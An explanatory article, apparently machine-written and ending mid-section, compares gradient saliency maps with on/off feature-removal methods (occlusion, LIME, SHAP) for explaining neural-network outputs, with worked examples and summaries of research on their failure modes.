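# Explaining a neural network's output by its gradient or by switching features on and off

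## What are the two ways to explain an output?

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, they score every part of the input by how much it mattered to the output. The scores can be shown as a heat map over the pixels of a photograph or as shading on the words of a film review. These methods are mostly used on neural networks, the models behind most current image and language systems. A network passes its input through many layers of arithmetic with millions or more adjustable numbers, and inspecting those numbers directly tells a person very little about why the network labeled a given photograph "wolf".

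There are two main ways to explain a network's output. The first is to take the derivative of the output with respect to each part of the input. The second is to replace parts of the input with a neutral value and record how the output changes. The two methods often give different results about which parts mattered, partly because they measure different things.

### Gradients and masks

To explain a network's output, we treat the network as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns one number, such as the probability that a photograph shows a Pomeranian. A network with a thousand classes returns a thousand such numbers, and an explanation deals with one at a time. A feature is a unit of input that an explanation scores, such as a pixel, an image patch, a word or a column of a table. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues,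 2024) points out that there are d unknown scores and only one prediction to constrain them, so infinitely many sets of scores fit. "Importance" therefore has no definite meaning without a further requirement, and the two approaches add different ones.

The gradient of f at x is the list of its partial derivatives, ∂f/∂x₁ to ∂f/∂x_d. Each is the slope of the output along one feature while the others are held fixed. A gradient explanation uses these slopes as feature scores, so each score measures how fast the output changes when that feature changes slightly. The slope is exact only in the limit of vanishingly small changes. The method also requires features that can change by small amounts, as pixel brightness can. Words can't, so a gradient for text has to be taken with respect to the numbers the network uses to represent each word.

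A mask is a list of ones and zeros with one entry per feature. A one means that the feature is on and keeps its value from x. A zero means that the feature is off and its value is replaced by an off value, often called a "baseline", which can be zero, an average, a blur or a sampled value. The replacement is needed because most networks cannot process an input with missing values. If x stays fixed, the network's output depends only on the mask, and this function of the mask is the masked output. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it as f(h_x(z′)), where z′ is the mask and h_x turns it back into an input for the network. The mask of all ones gives the original output. There are 2^d masks for d features, so an image divided into 20 patches has 1,048,576 masks.

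An on/off explanation scores features using the network's outputs when some features are switched off. The simplest version switches off one feature at a time and scores it by how much the output drops.

*Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes how ones and zeros can represent different kinds of data. For a sentence, a zero deletes a word. For a picture, it covers a patch, usually a "super-pixel" of similar neighbouring pixels. Numerical columns in a table are harder to represent. If "on" meant exactly 70 grams of sugar per 100 grams of a product, 0 grams and 100 grams would both count as off. The usual practice is therefore to divide the column into ranges and let "on" mean the same range as the row being explained.

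### A linear example

For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 0.1x₂ outputs 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3 at the input x = (0.1, 10). Here, switching a feature off sets it to zero.

| Feature | Value | Gradient | Drop in output on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| x₂ | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Raising x₁ by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, while raising x₂ by 0.01 raises it by 0.001, so by the gradient x₁ matters thirty times as much. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output from 1.3 to 1.0, while setting x₂ to zero lowers it to 0.3, so by removal x₂ matters more than three times as much. These opposite rankings are both correct, because x₁ is the better feature to adjust for a small increase in the output, even though x₂ accounts for more of the original 1.3.

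Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, have a version of this with money. Capital after ten years is 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The next dollar should clearly go where it returns ten. Yet $105,000 of the final $115,000 comes from the investment with the poor return. (The paper prints the other contribution as 1,000 where it should be 10,000, which leaves the ranking as it is.)

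In a linear model, the gradient is the slope, and the removal effect is the slope times the distance from the off value to the actual value, which is 3 × 0.1 for x₁ and 0.1 × 10 for x₂. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) treats the contribution to the change from a baseline as the canonical attribution for linear models, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) lists both the coefficient alone and the coefficient times the value as natural choices. In a real network, the slope changes between the off value and the actual value, so multiplying the gradient by the distance no longer gives the removal effect.

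The gradient ranking also depends on the units, and the removal ranking on the off value. If we measure x₂ in hundreds, its value becomes 0.1 and its coefficient becomes 10. The model behaves as before and the removal effects are still 0.3 and 1.0, but the gradient is now (3, 10), which ranks x₂ first. If we instead keep the original units and change the off value of x₂ from 0 to 9, its removal effect shrinks to 0.1, below that of x₁, while the gradient stays the same. Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features uses the average as the off value, multiplying the coefficient by the difference between the feature's value and its average. A feature whose value is close to its average therefore gets a score near zero, however large the value is.

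The distinction goes by several names. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), on networks for geoscience, calls it sensitivity versus attribution and illustrates it with sin(x₁) + cos(x₂) at the point (0, 0). The slope is 1 along x₁ and 0 along x₂, although the whole output of 1 comes from the cosine. Switching either feature off by setting it to zero would change nothing here, because both are already zero. Ancona and colleagues call gradients "local" and contributions relative to a baseline "global". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* reverses the terms: it calls the coefficient the global attribution and the coefficient times the value the local one. Both words are therefore best avoided.

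Confusing the questions can cause practical problems. *BALANCE* (2023), a method for tracing an anomaly in a monitored system to its cause, starts from a linear model but does not use the coefficients as scores, because a candidate cause can have a large coefficient and a value too small to account for the anomaly.

### Origins and uses

Gradient maps and occlusion maps for modern image networks both date from the end of 2013. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) took a network they had trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes and computed the derivative of one class's output with respect to every pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all these derivatives in a single backward pass. For each pixel, they kept the largest absolute derivative across the colour channels, and they displayed the result as a "saliency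 map". They justified the method by starting with a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance, and then treating the network as roughly linear near the given image. This defines importance as slope, which depends on the units of the input. The definition is therefore less arbitrary for pixels, which all share one unit, than for the columns of a table. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique from 2010.

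In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the output at each position to find out whether the network was locating the object or relying on its surroundings. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply, and if a ball in the same picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

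Two later methods gave the on/off family its present form. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which tries many random masks and fits a simple linear model, called a surrogate, to the masked outputs. A year later, Lundberg and Lee published SHAP, which divides the output among the features by a rule from cooperative game theory. They also showed that LIME and five other methods all explain an output as a sum of separate effects, using features that are each either on (1) or off (0). Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat linear approximation as a separate category from perturbation and gradients, but acknowledge that LIME also fits under perturbation. LIME needs only a model's outputs, so it also works where there is no useful gradient, as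 with a random forest. However, it can be slow. In 2016, it took about ten minutes to explain one prediction by Google's Inception image network.

Many uses of these explanations involve catching a model that is right for a bad reason. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, call such models "Clever Hans" predictors, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was reading the questioner's reactions. In one of their examples, the winning entry in the PASCAL VOC image-recognition contest recognised horses by a copyright watermark that happened to be common on the horse photographs. Organisers and participants had overlooked the watermark for years.

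Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately gave a classifier this kind of fault by training it on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the classifier at first, and three still did after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The same people answered twice about the same pictures, so a second look may explain part of the change. In another of their experiments, on telling Christian from atheist texts, one classifier scored 94.0% on its own test set and 57.3% on newly collected web pages. A second, cleaned-up classifier scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Choosing by test accuracy alone would have favored the first, but online workers who saw explanations of both usually chose the second, which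 did better on the new pages.

Removing features is the more natural way to find what in the input produced the output. The gradient is suited to finding a small change that would alter the output. For this use, Ancona and colleagues name the application of adversarial examples, which are inputs minimally altered to make a network fail.

### "Binarised" and "stable"

On/off explanations are also called binarised explanations, but "binarised" can describe either the inputs or the scores. SHAP binarises the inputs by using masks that switch each feature on or off, but its scores are ordinary numbers. Scores are binarised when an explanation marks each feature as selected or not selected, typically by keeping the highest-scoring ones. This selection doesn't require masks. Simonyan and colleagues made one from gradients. They took pixels above the 95th percentile of the saliency map as a sample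 of the object and pixels below the 30th as a sample of the background, and a segmentation program used these samples to cut out the object. LIME uses masks and also limits the number of features in the explanation, often to ten, but the selected features keep their weights. A claim that binarised explanations beat gradients could therefore be about the masks or the selection, and we can infer little about selection from evidence about masks.

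An explanation is stable if its feature scores change little when the input changes slightly. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) defines this formally for gradients. The explanation at x₀ is locally stable, with radius r and constant δ, if for any two inputs within distance r of x₀, the gradients differ by at most δ times the distance between those inputs. A linear model meets this condition with δ = 0. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) points out that a stable gradient can be large or small, so a network may have very stable explanations even though small changes to the input cause large changes in its output.

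Selection stability means that the prediction made with only the selected features on stays the same when some of the other features are switched back on. Even a linear model can lack it. Suppose the earlier example has a third feature, which subtracts 0.8 from the output at this input, and the decision is "yes" whenever the output exceeds 0.4. With all features on, the output is 0.5, so the decision is yes. With only x₂ on, the output is 1.0, which is also a yes. Switching the third feature back on lowers the output to 0.2, which changes the decision to no. The selection of x₂ is therefore unstable, even though the model's gradient is the same everywhere and its explanation stability is perfect.

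Predictive power is how accurately an explanation forecasts the output on changed inputs. In the three-feature model, the removal effects of 0.3, 1.0 and −0.8 forecast all eight masked outputs exactly because the effects add up. A stable method can still lack predictive power. For example, a method that gave every feature a score of 1, whatever the network and input, would be perfectly stable but carry no information about the output. Ancona and colleagues test one kind of predictive power with Sensitivity-n, which a method passes if the scores of any n features sum to the change in output when those features are switched off together. They prove that none of the methods they study, including occlusion, passes for every n unless the model behaves linearly. One score per feature cannot represent an interaction, which is the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects.

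## What does a gradient say, and how far from the input does it hold?

A gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes to the input, so the steadier the slopes are around the input, the more useful a gradient explanation is for real changes. Steadiness varies greatly between networks, and in ordinary ones the slopes can change within a tiny distance.

### Computing every slope at once

A network is a chain of simple operations, and by the chain rule of calculus, its slope is the product of the slopes of those operations. Backpropagation multiplies these slopes starting from the output, so it can reuse the intermediate results for every feature.

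A small example network has two features and two neurons, z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. Each neuron passes its value through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output is f = 3·ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). At the input (1, 2), z₁ is 4 and z₂ is −1, so the output is 12. Working backwards from the output, we find that it changes by 3 for each unit of z₁ and by 0 for each unit of z₂, whose ReLU is inactive. The slope along x₁ is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6, and the slope along x₂ is 3 × 1 + 0 × (−1) = 3. We calculate the 3 and the 0 once and use them for both features.

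The backward pass needs roughly one multiplication for each one in the forward pass, so computing all the partial derivatives takes about as much computation as running the network once more. Estimating them by slightly changing one feature at a time would take one extra run per feature, or 268,203 runs for a 299 × 299 pixel colour image.

### The error of a linear forecast

The gradient gives a forecast of the output at a changed input x + δ, where δ lists the change in each feature:

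f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

The last term multiplies each slope by the change in its feature and adds up the results. The approximation consists of the first terms of the Taylor expansion of f around x, and its error is the sum of the remaining terms.

To bound the error, suppose the gradient is locally stable in the sense defined earlier, changing at a rate of at most K. Write ‖δ‖ for the length of the step. After a fraction t of the step, the gradient has drifted by at most Kt‖δ‖ from its starting value. Adding up the effect of this drift over the whole step gives

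|f(x + δ) − f(x) − ∇f(x)·δ| ≤ ∫₀¹ Kt‖δ‖² dt = ½K‖δ‖²

The forecast change shrinks in proportion to the step, while the bound on the error shrinks with the square of the step. With a single feature, a slope of 1 and K = 100, a step of δ gives a forecast change of δ and an error of at most 50δ². The bound is at most 10% of the forecast change only when 50δ² ≤ 0.1δ, or δ ≤ 0.002. At a step of 0.02, the bound is as large as the forecast change. The function x − 50x² reaches this bound. Starting from x = 0, the forecast is a rise of 0.02, but the output at 0.02 is the same as at 0. Halving the step halves the bound on the relative error, but the bound reaches zero only in the limit, which is why a gradient holds exactly only for infinitesimal changes.

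Small changes to many features also add up to a long step. Changing each of the 784 pixels of a small image by 0.01 makes a step of length 0.28, and with K = 100 the error could be as large as 3.9.

For small enough changes, though, no other linear summary is better. Replacing the gradient with another list of slopes g adds an error of (∇f(x) − g)·δ to the forecast. This error shrinks only in proportion to the step, so its share of the forecast never disappears in directions where the two lists disagree. A surrogate like LIME's, which is fitted over large changes, can forecast those changes better, but it is less accurate close to the input.

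### Linear regions in ReLU networks

The bound assumes that the gradient changes gradually. In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each linear region, which is a set of inputs that activate the same ReLUs, and jumps at the region's border. In the example above, f equals 6x₁ + 3x₂ wherever z₁ is positive and z₂ is negative, so the gradient is (6, 3) throughout that region. Crossing the line x₁ = x₂ activates the second neuron and changes the gradient to (7, 2). The linear forecast has no error for a step of any length that stays within a region, but no finite K applies across a border.

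Switching off a feature can move the input across a border into another region. At (1, 2), setting x₁ to zero keeps the input in the same region, and the output drops by 6, as the gradient predicts. Setting x₂ to zero moves the input across the border, and the output drops by 5 instead of the predicted 6. In a classifier, the gradient's predictions within a region are exact for the logits (the raw class scores) but not for the probabilities computed from them.

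We find the distance from an input to the nearest border by dividing the absolute value of each neuron's z by the length of z's gradient and taking the smallest result. In the example, the two distances are 4/√5 ≈ 1.79 and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71, so the output's gradient is constant within a radius of about 0.71 around the input.

This radius can be very small in trained networks. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* reports it for a four-layer network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. Over 10,000 test images, the median radius was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091, and no two images shared a region. If only one pixel may change at a time, the median rises to 0.0053. With brightness scaled from 0 to 1, a change of 0.0053 is little more than one step of a 256-level grey scale.

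Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In their MNIST networks, the average distance stayed between about 0.4 and 1.5 divided by that number throughout training, or between 0.002 and 0.008 for a network with 192 neurons. It first grew and then shrank, a pattern that *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) also reports. A line through the all-zero input and a training image passed through about as many regions as the network had neurons. If the same ratio holds in the far larger networks now in use, their regions are tiny, but these experiments covered only small, fully connected networks.

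The gradient's forecast can still be good when the regions are small. A single border usually involves one neuron, and the jump in the gradient there may be slight, so a function can bend in a thousand places and still be nearly straight. The guarantee ends at the radius. Beyond it, the forecast's error depends on how many borders a change to the input crosses and whether the jumps cancel out.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, counted the borders crossed by straight lines between pairs of real inputs. They used 569 breast-tumour records with 30 measurements each, and their main network had 128 neurons in two layers. Before training, a line from a malignant case to a benign one crossed about 71 borders, and a line between two malignant cases crossed about 46. Training raised the first number by 18.6% and lowered the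 second by 24.1%. The directions of change were the same in all 50 combinations of data split and starting weights. In a three-layer network, the counts changed most in the last layer, by +30.5% and −48.5%. The gradient therefore changes more often along a line between cases with different diagnoses than along a line between cases with the same one. This is a problem for explanations, since users often want to know what would have changed the answer. However, the result comes from one small dataset.

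Networks can also be trained to have larger regions. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* adds a penalty that pushes the regions' borders away from the training points. On MNIST, this raised the median radius from 0.0006 to 0.0092 with accuracy still at 98%, and to 0.0297 with accuracy one percentage point lower. On a larger network for photographs, where the exact radius took too much computation to find, the typical change in the gradient between nearby images fell by only about 6%. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proposes a similar penalty, because the regions of normally trained networks were too small to give useful guarantees.

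### A slope that is too steep and one that is zero

Even a function that is almost a straight line can have a misleading gradient. The function f(x) = x + 0.01·sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of the line y = x, but its derivative, 1 + 10·cos(1000x), varies between −9 and 11. The derivative is 6.62 at x = 1 and −8.86 at x = 1.002. Extrapolating from the slope at x = 1 gives a rise of 0.013 over this step, but the output falls by just under 0.005. Here K is 10,000, so the error bound stays within 10% of the predicted change only for steps up to about 0.0001. Switching x off by changing it from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1.008, close to the drop of 1 along the line y = x.

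In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) use the same construction to show that two networks can perform almost equally well on every input but have unrelated gradients. They add a small, fast wave, ε·sin(mx), to the loss, which is the penalty that training minimises. The loss changes by at most ε, but each of its slopes can change by as much as m times ε, and m can be as large as we like.

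A gradient can also be zero for a feature that contributes to the output. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises with x until x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 its derivative is zero, yet setting x to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation. The feature has already had its full effect, so changing it slightly makes no difference. A more stable gradient wouldn't help, because the gradient here is already constant for all x above 1. One method meant to handle saturation, integrated gradients, averages the gradients along a path from the off value to the input.

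Saturation is common in confident classifiers. With two classes, the slope of the probability p with respect to the difference between the two logits is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999. The slope is therefore tiny when the network is very confident, even though removing the object from the picture might change the answer completely. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the slopes of the loss are also close to zero on very confident examples, so random noise from training can obscure them.

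### Shattered gradients

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, found behaviour similar to the sine example in untrained deep networks. They built networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLUs per layer, gave them random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative resembled a random walk, so it was similar at neighbouring inputs. With 24 layers, it resembled white noise, and knowing its value at one input was almost no help in predicting its value at the next.

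Their explanation is based on counting paths through the network. A gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every ReLU is active. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. A path that is active for one input therefore has a 50% chance at each layer of staying active for the other. The correlation between the two gradients falls to 1/2ᴸ after L layers, or about 0.001 after ten. The assumption about typical pairs fails for inputs close enough to activate nearly the same neurons, so the result doesn't rule out a small neighbourhood where the gradient is steady.

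Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve much more of the correlation. When they are combined with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L. For a network with 100 such layers, the theory gives 0.7 or 0.1, depending on how strongly each layer is scaled down. Balduzzi and colleagues were studying why very deep networks were hard to train, and they expected shattering to lessen during training. Their finding is a reason to suspect that depth can harm gradient explanations, but it isn't a measurement of any trained model's gradients.

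### Adding the same function to every logit

Using logits instead of probabilities avoids the flattening near p = 1, but Srinivas and Fleuret identified a different problem with them. A classifier turns its logits f₁, …, f_C into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

If we add the same function g(x) to every logit, the numerator and denominator of the softmax both gain a factor of exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities stay the same at every input, but the gradient of each logit changes by ∇g(x), and g can be any differentiable function.

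Suppose a classifier with inputs x₁ and x₂ has a wolf logit of 2x₁ and a husky logit of 0. At x₁ = 1, it gives wolf a probability of 88%. If we add 100x₂ to both logits, the probability is still 88%, but the wolf logit now has a slope of 100 in x₂ and 2 in x₁. A gradient heat map of this logit would show x₂ as by far the most important feature, even though x₂ has no effect on the probabilities.

Removal scores for a single logit have the same weakness, since switching off x₂ would now lower the wolf logit by 100x₂. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advise recording probabilities or accuracy instead of logits when testing explanations by deleting pixels. For gradients, one remedy is to explain the difference between two logits, where g cancels. The gradient of the loss is also unaffected by g, but the fast wave can still change it.

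The argument proves that predictions alone don't determine a logit's gradient, but not that ordinary training produces a misleading g. In fact, gradient maps of ordinary networks often resemble the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a logit can also be read as an estimate of how typical an image is of its class, in which case its gradient would point towards more typical images. To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Some versions had an extra penalty that made this estimate fit the data better, and one had a penalty that made it fit worse. They then set the pixels with the smallest gradients to the image's average value and measured the accuracy. The better-fitting versions kept the most accuracy and the worse-fitting one kept the least.

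In a second test, they used the gradients of all these networks to choose which pixels to delete for the ordinary network. The better-fitting networks' gradients identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. A good-looking gradient map may therefore reflect the data more than the particular model. The improvement came with a drop in accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% with the penalty designed for this purpose and to 76.6% with a simpler penalty on the length of the gradient.

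Training can also make gradients poor explanations without affecting accuracy. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) added a training term that pushed the input gradients to highlight an arbitrary patch in the top left corner of every image. The networks classified as accurately as before, but gradient-based explanations were significantly worse at finding the pixels that mattered. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, also failed.

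### Do gradients highlight the features a model relies on?

In the best-known test of this question, *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli used networks that nobody had tampered with. They ranked the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and made two new datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest. They then trained a new network on each and subtracted the second network's accuracy from the first's. A positive difference means that pixels with large gradients carry more information about the label than those with small gradients.

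The difference was positive for simple networks on photographs of house numbers. Gradients did no better than a random ranking for similar networks on pictures of clothing. For residual networks on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

Retraining avoids testing a network on half-empty images unlike any it has seen. However, it measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, and the original network may have relied on something else. Shah and colleagues therefore built a dataset in which they knew which part of each image contained the information about its class. Each image consists of two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a meaningless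 square pattern. The networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square pattern changed almost none of their predictions, yet their gradients highlighted both blocks. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues use "feature leakage" to mean that the gradient for one image also marks places where the deciding feature appears in other images. They prove that it occurs in a simplified version of the task for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. In their smallest example, an input has ten numbers, and a single 1 or −1 somewhere among the first five gives the label. The gradients of standard networks are equal at all five positions.

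A linear model shows the same leakage. If f is the sum of the first five inputs and only x₃ is nonzero, all five have a slope of 1, because changing any of them would change the output. Setting the inputs to zero one at a time changes the output only for x₃. The leakage occurs because the gradient measures sensitivity rather than contribution. A smoother function alone wouldn't remove it, since a linear function is already as smooth as possible.

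Plain gradients are more sensitive to changes in the model than several methods meant to improve on them, including integrated gradients. Shah and colleagues cite earlier experiments that scrambled a network's weights or its training labels. The plain gradients changed, as an explanation of the model should, while the other methods gave much the same pictures as before.

Adversarially trained networks, which learn from inputs altered to fool them, did much better in all of Shah and colleagues' tests. On the house numbers, with only the top 10% of pixels kept, they beat the standard networks by roughly 10–30% on the accuracy difference. On the two-block images, their gradients marked only the digit. Shah and colleagues leave open why adversarial training suppresses leakage. Srinivas, in *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, recommends robust training more generally. Two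 models can agree on infinitely many predictions and still have very different gradients, and smoothness limits how much the gradients can differ. But robust training produces a different network, so it cannot fix the gradient explanation of a model already in use.

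## What does switching features on and off measure?

On/off explanations use only a network's outputs, so two networks whose outputs match for every on/off combination of features get the same explanation, even if their gradients are unrelated. Switching features off also tests changes of a size people care about, such as losing a word or part of a picture. However, there are many combinations of features to switch off, and the scores depend on which ones we try and how much weight we give each.

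For an input with d features, let v(S) be the masked output when the features in the set S are on and the others are off. With two features there are four masked outputs: v(∅) with both features off, v({1}) and v({2}) with one on, and the original output v({1, 2}) with both on. Once we choose the input and the off values, an on/off explanation can depend only on the 2^d masked outputs, which it has to summarise in d scores.

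### Switching off one feature at a time

Occlusion scores feature i by how much the output drops when that feature alone is off:

aᵢ = v(all) − v(all except i)

This takes d + 1 runs of the network, one for the original input and one for each feature.

Zeiler and Fergus's grey square works this way, with each position of the square treated as one feature. In one of their photographs, the most active part of the network's fifth layer responded to lettering on a car, but covering the wheel changed the output most. Judging by activity alone would therefore have picked out the wrong part of the car. The size of the square also affects the map. *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and, judging by appearance, recommends 35 as a compromise between a sharp map and a smooth one.

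Occlusion measures what each feature adds when all the others are present. This is a problem when two features carry the same information. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate it with a small network that computes

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

The output rises with the sum of the inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. At the input (1, 1), with zero as the off value, the masked outputs are v(∅) = 0 and v({1}) = v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = 1. Occlusion gives x₁ a score of zero because x₂ alone keeps the output at 1, and it gives x₂ a score of zero because x₁ alone does the same. The gradient is also (0, 0), because the ReLU is inactive at (1, 1).

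Both methods therefore give zero to the network's only two features, although switching both off lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the earlier example of saturation with a single input, removing the input revealed the effect that the gradient missed, but removing two redundant inputs one at a time doesn't reveal their combined effect. The same thing can happen with a photograph if a dog's face and body are each enough to identify the dog.

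### LIME: random masks and a linear fit

LIME switches off several features at once. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Divide the input into features and choose what replaces each one when it is off.
2. Draw random masks and run the network on each masked input.
3. Give each mask m a weight π(m) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original input and σ sets how quickly the weight falls.
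4. Fit a linear function of the mask by minimising the weighted squared error:

Σ π(m) · (v(m) − w₀ − w₁m₁ − … − w_d m_d)²

Here v(m) is the output under mask m, whose entries are m₁ to m_d. The coefficients w₁ to w_d are the scores. To keep the explanation short, LIME first selects a limited number of features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then fits the model using only the selected features.

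The example with two inputs has only four masks, so we can use all of them. With equal weights, the best fit is 0.25 + 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂. Each score is the average output with the feature on minus the average output with it off, which is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The scores are nonzero because one of the masks has both features off.

We can measure how well the fit describes the masked outputs with R², the share of their variance that it explains:

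R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

The fit is off by 0.25 at all four masks, so the squared errors sum to 0.25. The squared deviations of 0, 1, 1 and 1 from their average of 0.75 sum to 0.75. The fit therefore explains two thirds of the variance.

The closeness weights can undo this success. If D is the Euclidean distance between masks, D² is the number of features that are off, and each additional feature switched off multiplies the weight by the same factor q. Each of the two scores is then q/(1 + q), which is 0.5 when q is 1, about 0.09 when q is 0.1, and close to zero when q is very small. When LIME concentrates on masks close to the original input, it gives nearly the same result as occlusion here, for the same reason.

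In practice, the weights can fall slowly as more segments are switched off. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes an implementation for images that uses cosine distance and a default width of 0.25. With 11 image segments, a mask with one segment off gets a weight of 0.98. A mask with half the segments off still gets about 0.50, so the neighbourhood of the original image includes pictures with half their content missing.

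The result also depends on how the masks are drawn. Ribeiro's version first picks how many features to keep, with every number equally likely. The *LIMEtree* version gives every mask the same chance, so with 100 features, about 96% of its masks have between 40 and 60 features on, and masks with nearly everything on hardly ever occur.

### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a network, we start with all features off and switch them on one by one in some order. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when it is switched on, averaged over all possible orders.

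In the example, whichever feature comes on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half the orders, so both Shapley values are 0.5.

Lundberg and Lee gave study participants a similar problem. Three men answer 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly, and as a group they win the highest of their scores in dollars, which is $5. Without the first man they would win $4, and without either of the others they would still win $5, so removing one man at a time accounts for only $1 of the winnings. The Shapley values, which average what each man adds over all the orders in which they could join, are $3, $2 and $0. The first man adds $5 if he joins before the second and $1 if he joins after him, while the second adds $4 if he joins before the first and nothing otherwise.

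We can replace the list of orders with a sum over masks:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain feature i, and |S| is the number of features in it. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S are switched on before i.

The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other scores meet three requirements. First, the scores must sum to the original output minus the output with everything off. Second, a feature already missing from the input must score zero. Third, if the model changes so that switching a feature on adds at least as much as before under every mask, the feature's score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee prove that, for a given way of switching features off, only Shapley values meet all three, assuming that the explanation consists of one additive score per feature. They don't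 prove that such an explanation predicts the masked outputs well.

KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from a linear fit like LIME's. Instead of a closeness weight, it gives a mask with k features on the weight

π(k) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, k) · k · (d − k) ]

where C(d, k) is the number of masks with k features on. The weight is infinite for the masks with everything on and everything off, so the fit must match those two outputs exactly. With 20 features, a mask with a single feature on has a weight of 0.05, as does a mask with a single feature off. A mask with ten features on has a weight of about 0.000001. LIME emphasises masks with most features on, whereas KernelSHAP treats "nearly everything on" and "nearly everything off" alike.

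In the example, the requirement to match both ends gives the function 0.5m₁ + 0.5m₂. Its scores are the same as those of the equally weighted fit, but its forecasts are different:

| x₁ | x₂ | Masked output | Equally weighted fit | KernelSHAP fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| off | on | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| on | on | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |

KernelSHAP is exact when both features are on or both are off, but it is off by 0.5 when only one is on, so its R² over the four masks is one third. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP can all be derived as linear fits over masks with squared error, which is one case of a more general kind of local approximation. The three methods differ in which masks they include and how much weight they give each one.

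### Separating single effects from interactions

No choice of weights can remove the error entirely, because no linear function of m₁ and m₂ takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 1. To see exactly what is missing, we can use the Fourier expansion, which writes any function of masks as a sum of 2^d terms, one for each set T of features:

v(S) = Σ F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|

F(T) = (1/2^d) · Σ v(S) · (−1)^|S∩T|

The first sum is over all sets T and the second over all sets S. The exponent |S∩T| is the number of features in T that are on, so the term for T changes sign whenever we switch a feature in T on or off.

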